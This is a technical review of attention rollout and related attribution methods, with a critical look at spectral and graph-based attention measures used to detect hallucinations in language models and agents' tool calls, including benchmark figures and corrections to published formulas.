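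### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema first tested the methods on a six-layer encoder, with hidden states of 128 numbers, that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and not on "cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then correlated these removal scores with the attention-based scores for the special token that feeds the classifier. They also used gradients as a second measure of importance. The averages over 2,000 sentences were:

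| Method | Correlation with removal | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw attention, layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow, layer 6 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In this model, rollout did far better than raw attention from the last layer, but barely better than raw attention from the first. First-layer attention weights refer directly to the input tokens, because information from different tokens has not yet been mixed in the hidden states.

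The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a pretrained encoder with about 66 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients at the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The methods may have done well on the verb task because the task is simple, with one word usually determining the answer, or because the model was small and trained only for that task.

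### What rollout leaves out

An attention weight sets how much of another token's value vector goes into a head's output, but doesn't reflect what that vector contains. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token with a tiny value vector and 0.1 to one with a large value vector, most of its output can come from the second token. Rollout still weights the first token nine times as heavily. This matters most for attention sinks, which often contribute little to the output.

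Rollout also assumes that the residual connection and attention contribute equally. In practice, the old state can be much larger than what attention adds to it, so rollout can greatly exaggerate how much the tokens mix. For example, a token that has no attention weight on itself keeps 0.1 per cent of its own weight after ten layers if the residual share is 0.5, but 35 per cent if the share is 0.9.

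Averaging the heads hides differences between them. If one head attends only to the subject of a sentence and seven others attend to the first token, the subject gets an eighth of the weight, even if the output depends mainly on the head that attends to the subject. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or remove the information that attention brings in.

Attention weights are never negative, so rollout can't distinguish a token that supports an answer from one that counts against it. It also gives the same scores for every possible answer. A token can affect where other tokens attend, through the queries and keys, while contributing little to their states directly. Rollout misses this influence because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

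### ALTI and other successors

Later methods keep the multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with better estimates of each token's contribution. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced one such method, ALTI. It uses the fact that a token's state after the attention step is a sum of vectors, one from each input token, plus a constant. These vectors reflect the attention weights, the value vectors, all the heads, the rescaling of the state and the actual size of the residual.

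Let y be the new state and T the vector that one token contributes to it. ALTI gives that token the score

score = max(0, |y| − |y − T|)

where |·| is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. It divides the scores by their total, so that they add up to one, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. The sum of absolute values gives less weight to outlier dimensions than ordinary length, which squares every coordinate.

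Suppose one token contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−2, 1), so that y is (3, 1) and |y| is 4. The first vector is 3 away from y and scores 1. The second is 5 away and scores 0, so the first token gets all the credit. An earlier method that compares vector lengths would give the second token about 31 per cent. Neither answer is obviously right, because the second vector points away from the result, but without it the state would be (5, 0) instead of (3, 1).

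Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on encoders with roughly 66 to 125 million parameters. They removed up to half of the tokens, starting with those that a method ranked highest, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's prediction. A larger fall is better. For BERT, the results were:

| Method | Short film reviews | Business reviews | Long film reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
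| Rollout | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Globenc | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| ALTI | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Globenc multiplies across layers as rollout does, but it measures each contribution by its length and includes the value vectors and the actual residual. Its better scores suggest that rollout's main weakness is the matrices it multiplies, not the multiplication itself. Rollout had the worst score on all four tasks, including the verb task, where it had looked so good in the smaller model.

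ALTI fixes only part of the problem because it leaves out the feed-forward networks and the final classifier, so it can't give separate explanations for different answers. Other successors multiply attention weights by their gradients, which makes the scores specific to one answer. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht did this for attention flow and compared it with other methods on five text-classification datasets. Their gradient-weighted flow was the best at identifying the most important tokens on four of the five. Compared with raw attention, plain flow did better on four datasets and plain rollout did worse on four.

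### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating whether attention explains predictions before rollout appeared. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that it often does not, based on tests of recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Summarising this side of the debate, Biccari and colleagues report that attention weights can correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions. The second finding makes it hard to say that the pattern a model actually used explains its prediction.

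The argument from weak correlation assumes that the other measure is right. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defended attention in 2019, warned against treating gradients as the ground truth. Different methods of measuring importance also often give conflicting results. The argument from alternative patterns has a gap too. Even if other attention weights could have produced the same answer, the model used its actual weights to compute it.

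Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation should do. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its answer. Highlighting "good" in a positive review is plausible even if the model relied on another word. Attention weights are part of the computation, which is some reason to think they are faithful, but the value vectors and feed-forward networks can change how those weights affect the output. Abnar and Zuidema accept that attention is not the same as explanation but think it can still support useful interpretations.

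### Recent tests on image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so rollout can produce a heatmap of the image. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether an explanation method is more faithful when it reads the model's mechanism directly, as rollout does with attention. They trained four image classifiers, with 5 to 28 million parameters, to recognise defects on maps of silicon wafers. They used rollout for the vision transformer and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, for the others.

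They then removed pixels from the most to the least important and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A lower area is better, because it means that the probability fell quickly. In one test they replaced the removed pixels with zeros, and in another they blurred them:

| Model and method | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
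| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Rollout was clearly the best with zeros but nearly the worst with blur. Jia and colleagues consider zeros more suitable for wafer maps, where zero means background, and point out that blurring can leave part of a defect visible. Even so, the result depends on the test as much as on the method. Rollout and Grad-CAM were also applied to different networks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

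RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the effect on the prediction, scored 0.09 on the same vision transformer with zeros. This was much better than rollout, though rollout needs only one run of the model. On photographs of industrial products, rollout had the worst removal score of the four pairs (0.77), but its heatmaps overlapped best with the defects that people had marked, so a heatmap can match what a person would look for without showing what the model relied on.

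*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compares four methods on vision transformers, to avoid confusing differences between methods with differences between models. Each method's score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rollout scored 0.27 and the other three methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. The gap was wider on two other image collections, where rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18 and the others scored at least 0.39.

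How patches are removed also matters in medical images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, includes plain rollout and a version weighted by gradients. The gradient-weighted version and Grad-CAM did best when the most important regions were removed, but which of the two came first depended on what replaced those regions. The study's later tests blocked attention to the removed patches instead of painting over them.

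### Recent tests on decoders

The most informative recent test of rollout on a decoder uses a model that reads both images and text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, had Qwen3-VL-8B answer questions from six visual reasoning benchmarks and kept its written reasoning and answer fixed. They then removed image and text tokens in order of importance, or restored them in that order, and measured the likelihood of the original response. These are the averages over the six benchmarks when they ranked image and text tokens together:

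| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Attention rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

ReAGent replaces tokens and observes the effect, AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network, and VTRACE is Yuan and colleagues' proposed method. A random ranking should score about the same in both columns, because the model sees random subsets of the tokens in both cases. Rollout's gap of 0.24 between the columns therefore suggests that it contains information about which inputs mattered, but the gap is smaller than AttnLRP's (0.31) or VTRACE's (0.43). Rollout tends to rank early tokens highly, so a ranking by position alone would be another useful baseline.

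VTRACE builds on rollout. It measures how closely the vector that one token contributes through attention matches the total change in another token's state, so it includes the value vectors. It then adds up all the direct and indirect paths between tokens, including those that pass through the model's written reasoning. In one example where an officer's cap was important to the answer, the relevant image patch ranked 164th of 176 when Yuan and colleagues counted only direct contributions, 51st when they followed the strongest path and 2nd when they added up all the paths. Without indirect paths, VTRACE's average score for restoring tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.47. These results support the idea behind rollout that influence can travel through many weak paths.

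*Saliency-R1* (2026) also uses rollout as a baseline, on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and reports that its own method was at least as faithful as the baselines.

Two studies of text-only decoders show how difficult a fair test of rollout would be, although neither includes rollout. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. The test favours methods with higher average scores because it keeps more words for them. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got a better result than raw attention, which kept 17 (0.13 against 0.05).

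Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, raw attention from the last layer then beat random scores at finding words that preserve the prediction when kept (0.49 against 0.43 in one model and 0.46 against 0.37 in the other). It did little or no better than random at finding the words whose removal would most change the prediction (0.77 against 0.78 in one model and 0.51 against 0.50 in the other).

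Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh raise a different objection to removal tests. Decoders learn to continue ordinary text, so removing words may confuse them whichever words are removed. They called an altered text abnormal if its surprisal was above that of 99 per cent of the original texts. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, replacing important words with an "unknown" marker made at least 97 per cent of the texts abnormal, while having a second language model rewrite those words made only 1 to 11 per cent abnormal.

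They then measured what percentage of the words the second model had to rewrite to change a prediction, stopping at 50 per cent. On short film reviews, with a fine-tuned Gemma model, it had to rewrite about 34 per cent of the words when a simple gradient method chose them, compared with about 45 per cent when they were chosen at random. Integrated gradients, a popular method, did no better than random choice. Rollout would need to pass the same test before anyone could rely on it for text decoders.

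### One prediction and general ability

All these tests concern which inputs mattered for a particular prediction. There is little evidence on whether rollout also tracks how well a model performs. In the age-prediction models, the Dobrushin coefficient fell steeply with depth while accuracy hardly changed. On the wafer maps with zeros, rollout produced the most faithful heatmaps for the least accurate of the four classifiers. That classifier's balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was 80 per cent, compared with 82 to 90 per cent for the others.

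A good explanation should also be faithful when the model is wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE was about as faithful for incorrect answers (removal score 0.18) as for correct ones (0.17). A faithful explanation is therefore little evidence that the answer is right.

The heatmap could still be informative. For example, a model might be wrong more often when rollout gives little weight to the passage that contains the answer. To test this, researchers could hold the passage's length and position fixed and check whether that weight predicts errors on new questions better than the probability the model assigns to its answer.

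Yuan and colleagues found a link between attribution and performance, but only by using VTRACE in training. They used its scores to decide which tokens should get more credit during reinforcement learning of Qwen3-VL-4B. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 65.3 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent for the same training without the scores. An attribution method can therefore be useful as a training signal, but this result does not show that rollout scores would have the same effect, or that a model's attention patterns indicate how capable it is.

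## Spectral and graph measures of attention maps

Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers to estimate where a state's information came from. Other methods treat each attention matrix as a network of tokens and summarise it with a few eigenvalues. Researchers use these spectral measures mainly to detect hallucinations, here meaning answers that are false or that the source text does not support. The detectors often do better than token probabilities, but much of their accuracy comes from training on labelled answers. Some of the eigenvalues are also simple averages that contain little information about the network's shape.

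### From an attention matrix to a graph

To turn an attention matrix into a graph, researchers make each token a node and each attention weight the strength of a link between two tokens. They then compute the graph's Laplacian,

L = D − A

where A contains the link strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of degrees. A token's degree is the total strength of its links.

Most of the theory is about undirected graphs, whose links are equally strong both ways. The smallest eigenvalue of their Laplacian is always 0. The second-smallest, the Fiedler value, is 0 if the graph consists of separate pieces and small if only weak links connect two large parts. To make this exact, take any group of up to half the tokens, add up the links that leave it and divide by the number of tokens in the group. If h is the lowest result for any group, the Cheeger inequality gives

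h ≥ Fiedler value / 2

A high Fiedler value therefore rules out a bottleneck.

For example, suppose two attention heads process the same four tokens:

| Token | Attention in head 1 | Attention in head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Third | (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| Fourth | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) |

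Averaging the attention in the two directions makes these graphs undirected. Head 1 then links the first token only to the third and the second only to the fourth, so its graph has two disconnected parts and its Fiedler value is 0. In head 2, every token connects to every other token, directly or through one other token, and the Fiedler value is 0.4.

### A detector built on the largest eigenvalues

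A bottleneck could keep information in the prompt from reaching the answer. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suggested that disruptions of this kind might accompany hallucinations. Their detector, LapEigvals, works as follows:

1. Record the attention matrix of every head while the model answers a question.
2. Compute each head's Laplacian, using as a token's degree the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens.
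3. Keep the largest eigenvalues of each head, up to 100.
4. Reduce all these numbers to 512 with principal component analysis.
5. Train a logistic regression on answers that another language model has labelled as correct or hallucinated.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so each answer can yield over 100,000 eigenvalues. On new questions from six question-answering datasets, the detector reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89 with this model. It beat the other attention-based detectors on five of the six. Results were broadly similar for Llama 3.2 3B and for Phi-3.5, which has about 4 billion parameters.

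Their initial evidence for using the Laplacian was weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, its eigenvalues differed significantly between correct and hallucinated TriviaQA answers in 91 per cent of heads, compared with 80 per cent for an earlier score based on self-attention. But they counted ten eigenvalues per head as separate observations, and having ten times as many data points makes a small difference more likely to be significant.

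### The eigenvalues are sink scores minus self-attention

Unlike the undirected graphs above, LapEigvals keeps the direction of attention. Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones, so both the attention matrix and its Laplacian have only zeros above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of such a triangular matrix are simply its diagonal entries. The 2025 paper already used this fact to avoid a costly calculation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, then pointed out what the entries measure:

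eigenvalue of token i = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

Here aᵢᵢ is the token's attention to itself, and sᵢ is its sink score, the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. Attention sinks have high sink scores.

Take a head whose attention matrix has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3):

| Token | Attention received | Tokens that can attend to it | Sink score | Self-attention | Eigenvalue |
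|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3 | 3 | 0.77 | 1 | −0.23 |
| Second | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | −0.10 |
| Third | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |

The 2026 paper's formula has a small indexing error. It numbers the tokens from 1 to T but divides the attention that token i receives by T − i. This would give the first token here an impossible average of 1.15 and would divide by zero for the last. The divisor should be T − i + 1, which matches the definition in the 2025 paper.

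The identity implies that the last token's eigenvalue in LapEigvals is always 0, because no other token can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is s₁ − 1, which is at most 0. A short list of the largest eigenvalues may therefore leave out the first token, even though it is usually the strongest sink.

The eigenvalues also can't reveal a bottleneck, because they depend only on how much attention each token receives in total and how much it gives itself, not on which later tokens the attention comes from. In the four-token example, both heads have the eigenvalues −0.55, −0.40, −0.10 and 0, although one graph is in two pieces and the other is connected. LapEigvals may detect hallucinations well, but that would not be evidence for the bottleneck hypothesis that motivated it.

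### Links between sinks and other detectors

Binkowski and colleagues argue that three other attention-based detectors also rely on sinks. In the three-token example, if the first token is the prompt and the other two are the answer, the detectors compute the following:

| Detector | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | Average logarithm of self-attention | −0.80 |
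| Lookback ratio | Average attention to prompt tokens compared with answer tokens | 0.6 against 0.2 for the third token |
| Spanning tree | Shortest set of links that joins the answer tokens to the prompt | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the log-determinant depends only on how much attention each token gives itself. It is less closely linked to sinks, because a token has little attention left for itself whether it gives most of it to a sink or spreads it evenly over many earlier tokens. Changing the third row to (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) lowers the first token's sink score from 0.77 to 0.68 but leaves the log-determinant unchanged.

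Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the lookback ratio has no algebraic relation to sink scores. The two are connected only because each token's attention weights have a fixed sum. A strong sink at the first token can make an answer look well grounded in the prompt even if the model draws little from the rest of it.

The spanning-tree method defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention between them. A sink is close to many tokens, so the tree is likely to include its links. But the method merges the whole prompt into one node, so the tree can be just as short when each answer token attends to a different part of the prompt and there is no sink. Only the Laplacian eigenvalues have an exact relation to sink scores.

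### SinkProbe

If sink scores carry the useful information, a detector could use them directly. SinkProbe sorts the sink scores in each head, keeps the largest and trains a logistic regression on them. Binkowski and colleagues compared it with other detectors on four models and seven datasets of factual questions and mathematics. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations. Averaged over the seven datasets, the AUROCs were:

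| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3.5 (4B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant, no labels | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Log-determinant, trained | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Spanning tree | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SinkProbe | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

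SinkProbe's advantage is consistent but small. In 21 of its 23 wins, the margin over the next-best detector was below 0.015, which is often less than the variation between test splits. The two larger margins were on UMWP, a set of maths word problems that includes unanswerable ones. The researchers also chose the number of scores per head that gave the best result, which may have helped SinkProbe slightly.

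Training on labels affects AUROC more than the choice of measure does. The first two rows of the table use the same quantity, but the first averages it over all heads, while the second learns a separate weight for each head. Learning the weights raises the AUROC by about 0.1, which is more than the gap between the best and worst trained detectors. Because a probe can give one head a positive weight and another a negative one, its success shows that some combination of heads separates the two groups of answers in that dataset, not that hallucinated answers have stronger sinks in general.

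The trained log-determinant also does nearly as well as SinkProbe, although it uses only each token's attention to itself. With Llama 3.2 3B on UMWP, it scored higher (0.81 against 0.76). This weakens the claim that sinks are the common signal behind all the detectors. Many features of the attention matrix may correlate with whatever distinguishes the answers.

To find out which scores mattered, the researchers trained a version of the probe that sets most weights to zero. It kept between 38 and 510 scores, about 1 to 4 per cent of the total. The strongest sink in a head was almost always in the prompt, usually at the start token, while weaker ones were often in the answer. In both places, the top sinks were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and markers of the answer's format. Some of the signal could therefore come from the answer's layout, which a classifier could detect from the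 text.

### Sinks with large value vectors

Many attention sinks have short value vectors, so they add little to a head's output however much attention they receive. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are linked mainly to the sinks with long value vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, they measured the length of the attention output at tokens the probe relied on, and compared hallucinated answers with correct ones. On school mathematics and factual questions, the lengths differed most in the middle layers, where the probe's weights were also largest.

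The match did not hold in every layer, and two quantities that both peak in the middle layers may not be directly connected. The researchers note that the result is not causal. They could test the idea by multiplying each sink score by the length of the value vector and checking whether the AUROC rises. To test whether sinks contribute to hallucinations, they would have to change the sinks, for example with the modified softmax that nearly removed first-token sinks in small GPT-2 models.

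### Graph signals and false statements

Other methods first average the attention matrix with its transpose, as in the four-token example. The resulting matrix is not triangular, so its eigenvalues no longer equal sink scores minus self-attention. For the three-token head, they are 0, 0.42 and 0.98 instead of −0.23, −0.10 and 0. These eigenvalues can reflect bottlenecks, but averaging discards the direction of attention.

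Sinks still affect these graphs. If all attention goes to the first token, the graph is a star with links of strength 0.5, and its Fiedler value is 0.5 regardless of text length. By this measure, information flows well, even if the first token's value vector is so short that almost no information passes through it.

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, combined such graphs with hidden states. The Dirichlet energy of a layer is

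energy = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|²

where wᵢⱼ is the link between two tokens, xᵢ and xⱼ are their hidden states, and the sum runs over all pairs. The energy is high when strongly linked tokens have very different states. A second measure, the high-frequency energy ratio, is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors vary sharply between linked tokens.

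In three GPT-2 models, the energy of true statements rose to a peak and fell by the last layer. Noël interprets this "energy mountain" as a sign of reliable reasoning. A simpler explanation is the first token, whose hidden state becomes extremely long in GPT-2's middle layers and shrinks again near the output. Because this token is also a sink, the energy calculation multiplies its strong links by very large differences between hidden states. Repeating the calculation without the first token would show how much of the rise and fall remains.

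Noël also built a detector from the last layer's Fiedler value. It classified 71 of 80 statements correctly (89 per cent), compared with 60 (75 per cent) for perplexity. Since 50 of the statements were true, always answering "true" would have scored 63 per cent. The detector used a separate threshold for each subject, which is a lot of tuning for so few examples.

The direction of the effect also changed between models. These are the average Fiedler values in the last layer for true statements and for one type of false statement:

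| Model | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

False statements had better-connected graphs than true ones in the GPT-2 models, but less connected graphs in the newer models. A threshold that flags false statements in one model could therefore flag true ones in another.

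### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent can also hallucinate when it calls a tool, for example by inventing a function or filling in the wrong value. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, tested whether attention graphs reveal such calls before the agent carries them out. The study used 1,000 calls from each of three models, of which 20 to 22 per cent were hallucinated. At each layer, Noël computed the Fiedler value and three measures that combine the graph with the hidden states. The best combinations of five measures gave these AUROCs:

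| Model | Five spectral measures | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.875 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.900 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.845 | 0.71 |

The gain for Qwen is smaller than it looks. An AUROC of 0.28 means perplexity ranks the calls backwards, so reversing the score would give 0.72. Noël chose the direction of each spectral measure from data, and the direction for perplexity should be chosen the same way. With that change, the gains are between 0.11 and 0.16.

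Selection may explain part of what remains. A 32-layer model offers 128 measures and about 265 million ways to choose five of them, so some combinations will fit a sample well by chance. The best single measure reached 0.80 in Mistral, almost the same as perplexity, and 0.81 in Qwen. The method needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set its thresholds, although Noël calls it "training-free", and the thresholds don't carry over to other models or very different tools.

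The paper's most prominent result is its least useful. A single measure at layer 26 of Llama caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2 per cent). But only 23.6 per cent of the calls it flagged were hallucinated, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 with a precision of 21.7 per cent. The measure's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. Noël rightly calls the same pattern "illusory" when perplexity produces it in Qwen.

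### Using the whole spectrum

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that a few eigenvalues waste most of the information in the spectrum. The method borrows formulas from physics and treats the eigenvalues λ of each layer's symmetric Laplacian as energy levels. One of its quantities is the free energy,

F(β) = −ln(Σ e^(−βλ)) / β

where β is a setting that controls which eigenvalues matter most. A high β emphasises the smallest ones, and a low β includes them all. The method computes this and two related quantities at 20 values of β, plus 30 numbers that describe the spacing of the eigenvalues. A 32-layer model therefore yields 2,880 numbers per answer, on which Khazem trains a logistic regression.

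The AUROC averaged 0.763 across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets. Perplexity scored 0.639, and a probe on four measures from Noël's work scored 0.739. Laplacian eigenvalues scored 0.698, but Khazem averaged the heads and took only ten eigenvalues per layer. LapEigvals takes up to 100 from every head and usually did best with the maximum, so Khazem tested a weak version of that method.

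Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The appendix gives 0.798 for what appears to be the same average. When Khazem trained a probe on Llama 3 8B and tested it on five other models, it averaged 0.833 over the six datasets, better than probes trained and tested on the same model. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.840, against 0.683 for the same-model probes. Probes rarely do better on an unfamiliar model. The models also have different numbers of layers, so the same 2,880 weights can't apply to all of them directly. The gain over perplexity is uncertain until someone resolves these discrepancies.

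Khazem also tested a score that can be computed without labels. In many large random matrices, neighbouring eigenvalues tend to be spaced apart, whereas independent random values often fall close together. The score measures how far the attention spectrum departs from the random-matrix pattern, and its average AUROC was 0.71. Hallucinated answers scored higher than correct ones on four sets of factual questions, but lower on both sets of maths problems. Users therefore need some labelled examples from each type of task to know whether a high score suggests a hallucination or a correct answer.

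### Tests on unseen datasets

A probe that has learned something general about hallucination should work on questions from a different source. The 2025 study by Binkowski and colleagues tested this by training probes on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B and applying them to five other datasets:

| Test dataset | Log-determinant | Attention eigenvalues | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
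| NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| HaluEval | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| CoQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The eigenvalues of a triangular attention matrix are its diagonal entries, the weights that tokens give themselves, so the first two detectors use only those weights. The Laplacian also includes the attention that tokens receive. This improved results on every dataset except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The probe scored close to chance on TruthfulQA, while one trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.83 there but only 0.53 to 0.63 on the other datasets.

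The good results on NQ-Open and HaluEval show that the probe did not just memorise features of TriviaQA. But the model answered all the questions with the same prompt, which asked for brief answers, so any shortcut based on length or format could also carry over between datasets. The SinkProbe results all come from training and testing on the same dataset.

### Controls for answer length

All these detectors could use text length as a shortcut. If every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, the first token's sink score is 0.29 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 100, although the head follows the same rule in both. Neither averaging the attention received nor sorting the scores removes the effect of length.

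Khazem's features encode length even more directly. When β is close to 0, every term in the sum is close to 1, so the free energy is about −ln(n)/β for a text of n tokens. At the lowest β in the study, 0.01, it is about −460 for 100 tokens and −530 for 200, almost regardless of the attention pattern. A logistic regression can then use length to predict errors. Khazem also counts most factual answers as correct if they contain the reference answer anywhere, so longer answers are more likely to pass.

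*The Illusion of Progress* shows that this concern is realistic. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, simple rules based on the average length of several answers, or on how much their length varies, rivalled much more complex detectors. The study's perplexity results also allow a rough comparison between SinkProbe and token probabilities, which both studies by Binkowski and colleagues lack. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity scored 0.70 on NQ-Open and 0.69 on SQuAD, while SinkProbe scored 0.79 and 0.80. The studies used different prompts and judges, and SinkProbe had labelled training data, so the gap of about 0.1 doesn't measure the value of attention alone. A better test would train a probe on token probabilities and length, then measure how much adding the sink scores improves it.

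None of the spectral comparisons above reports results for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran this simple check on a trained detector, the Latent Critic, testing it within four equal groups of answers split by length. The AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, so length can't explain most of the detector's success. It fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 answers.
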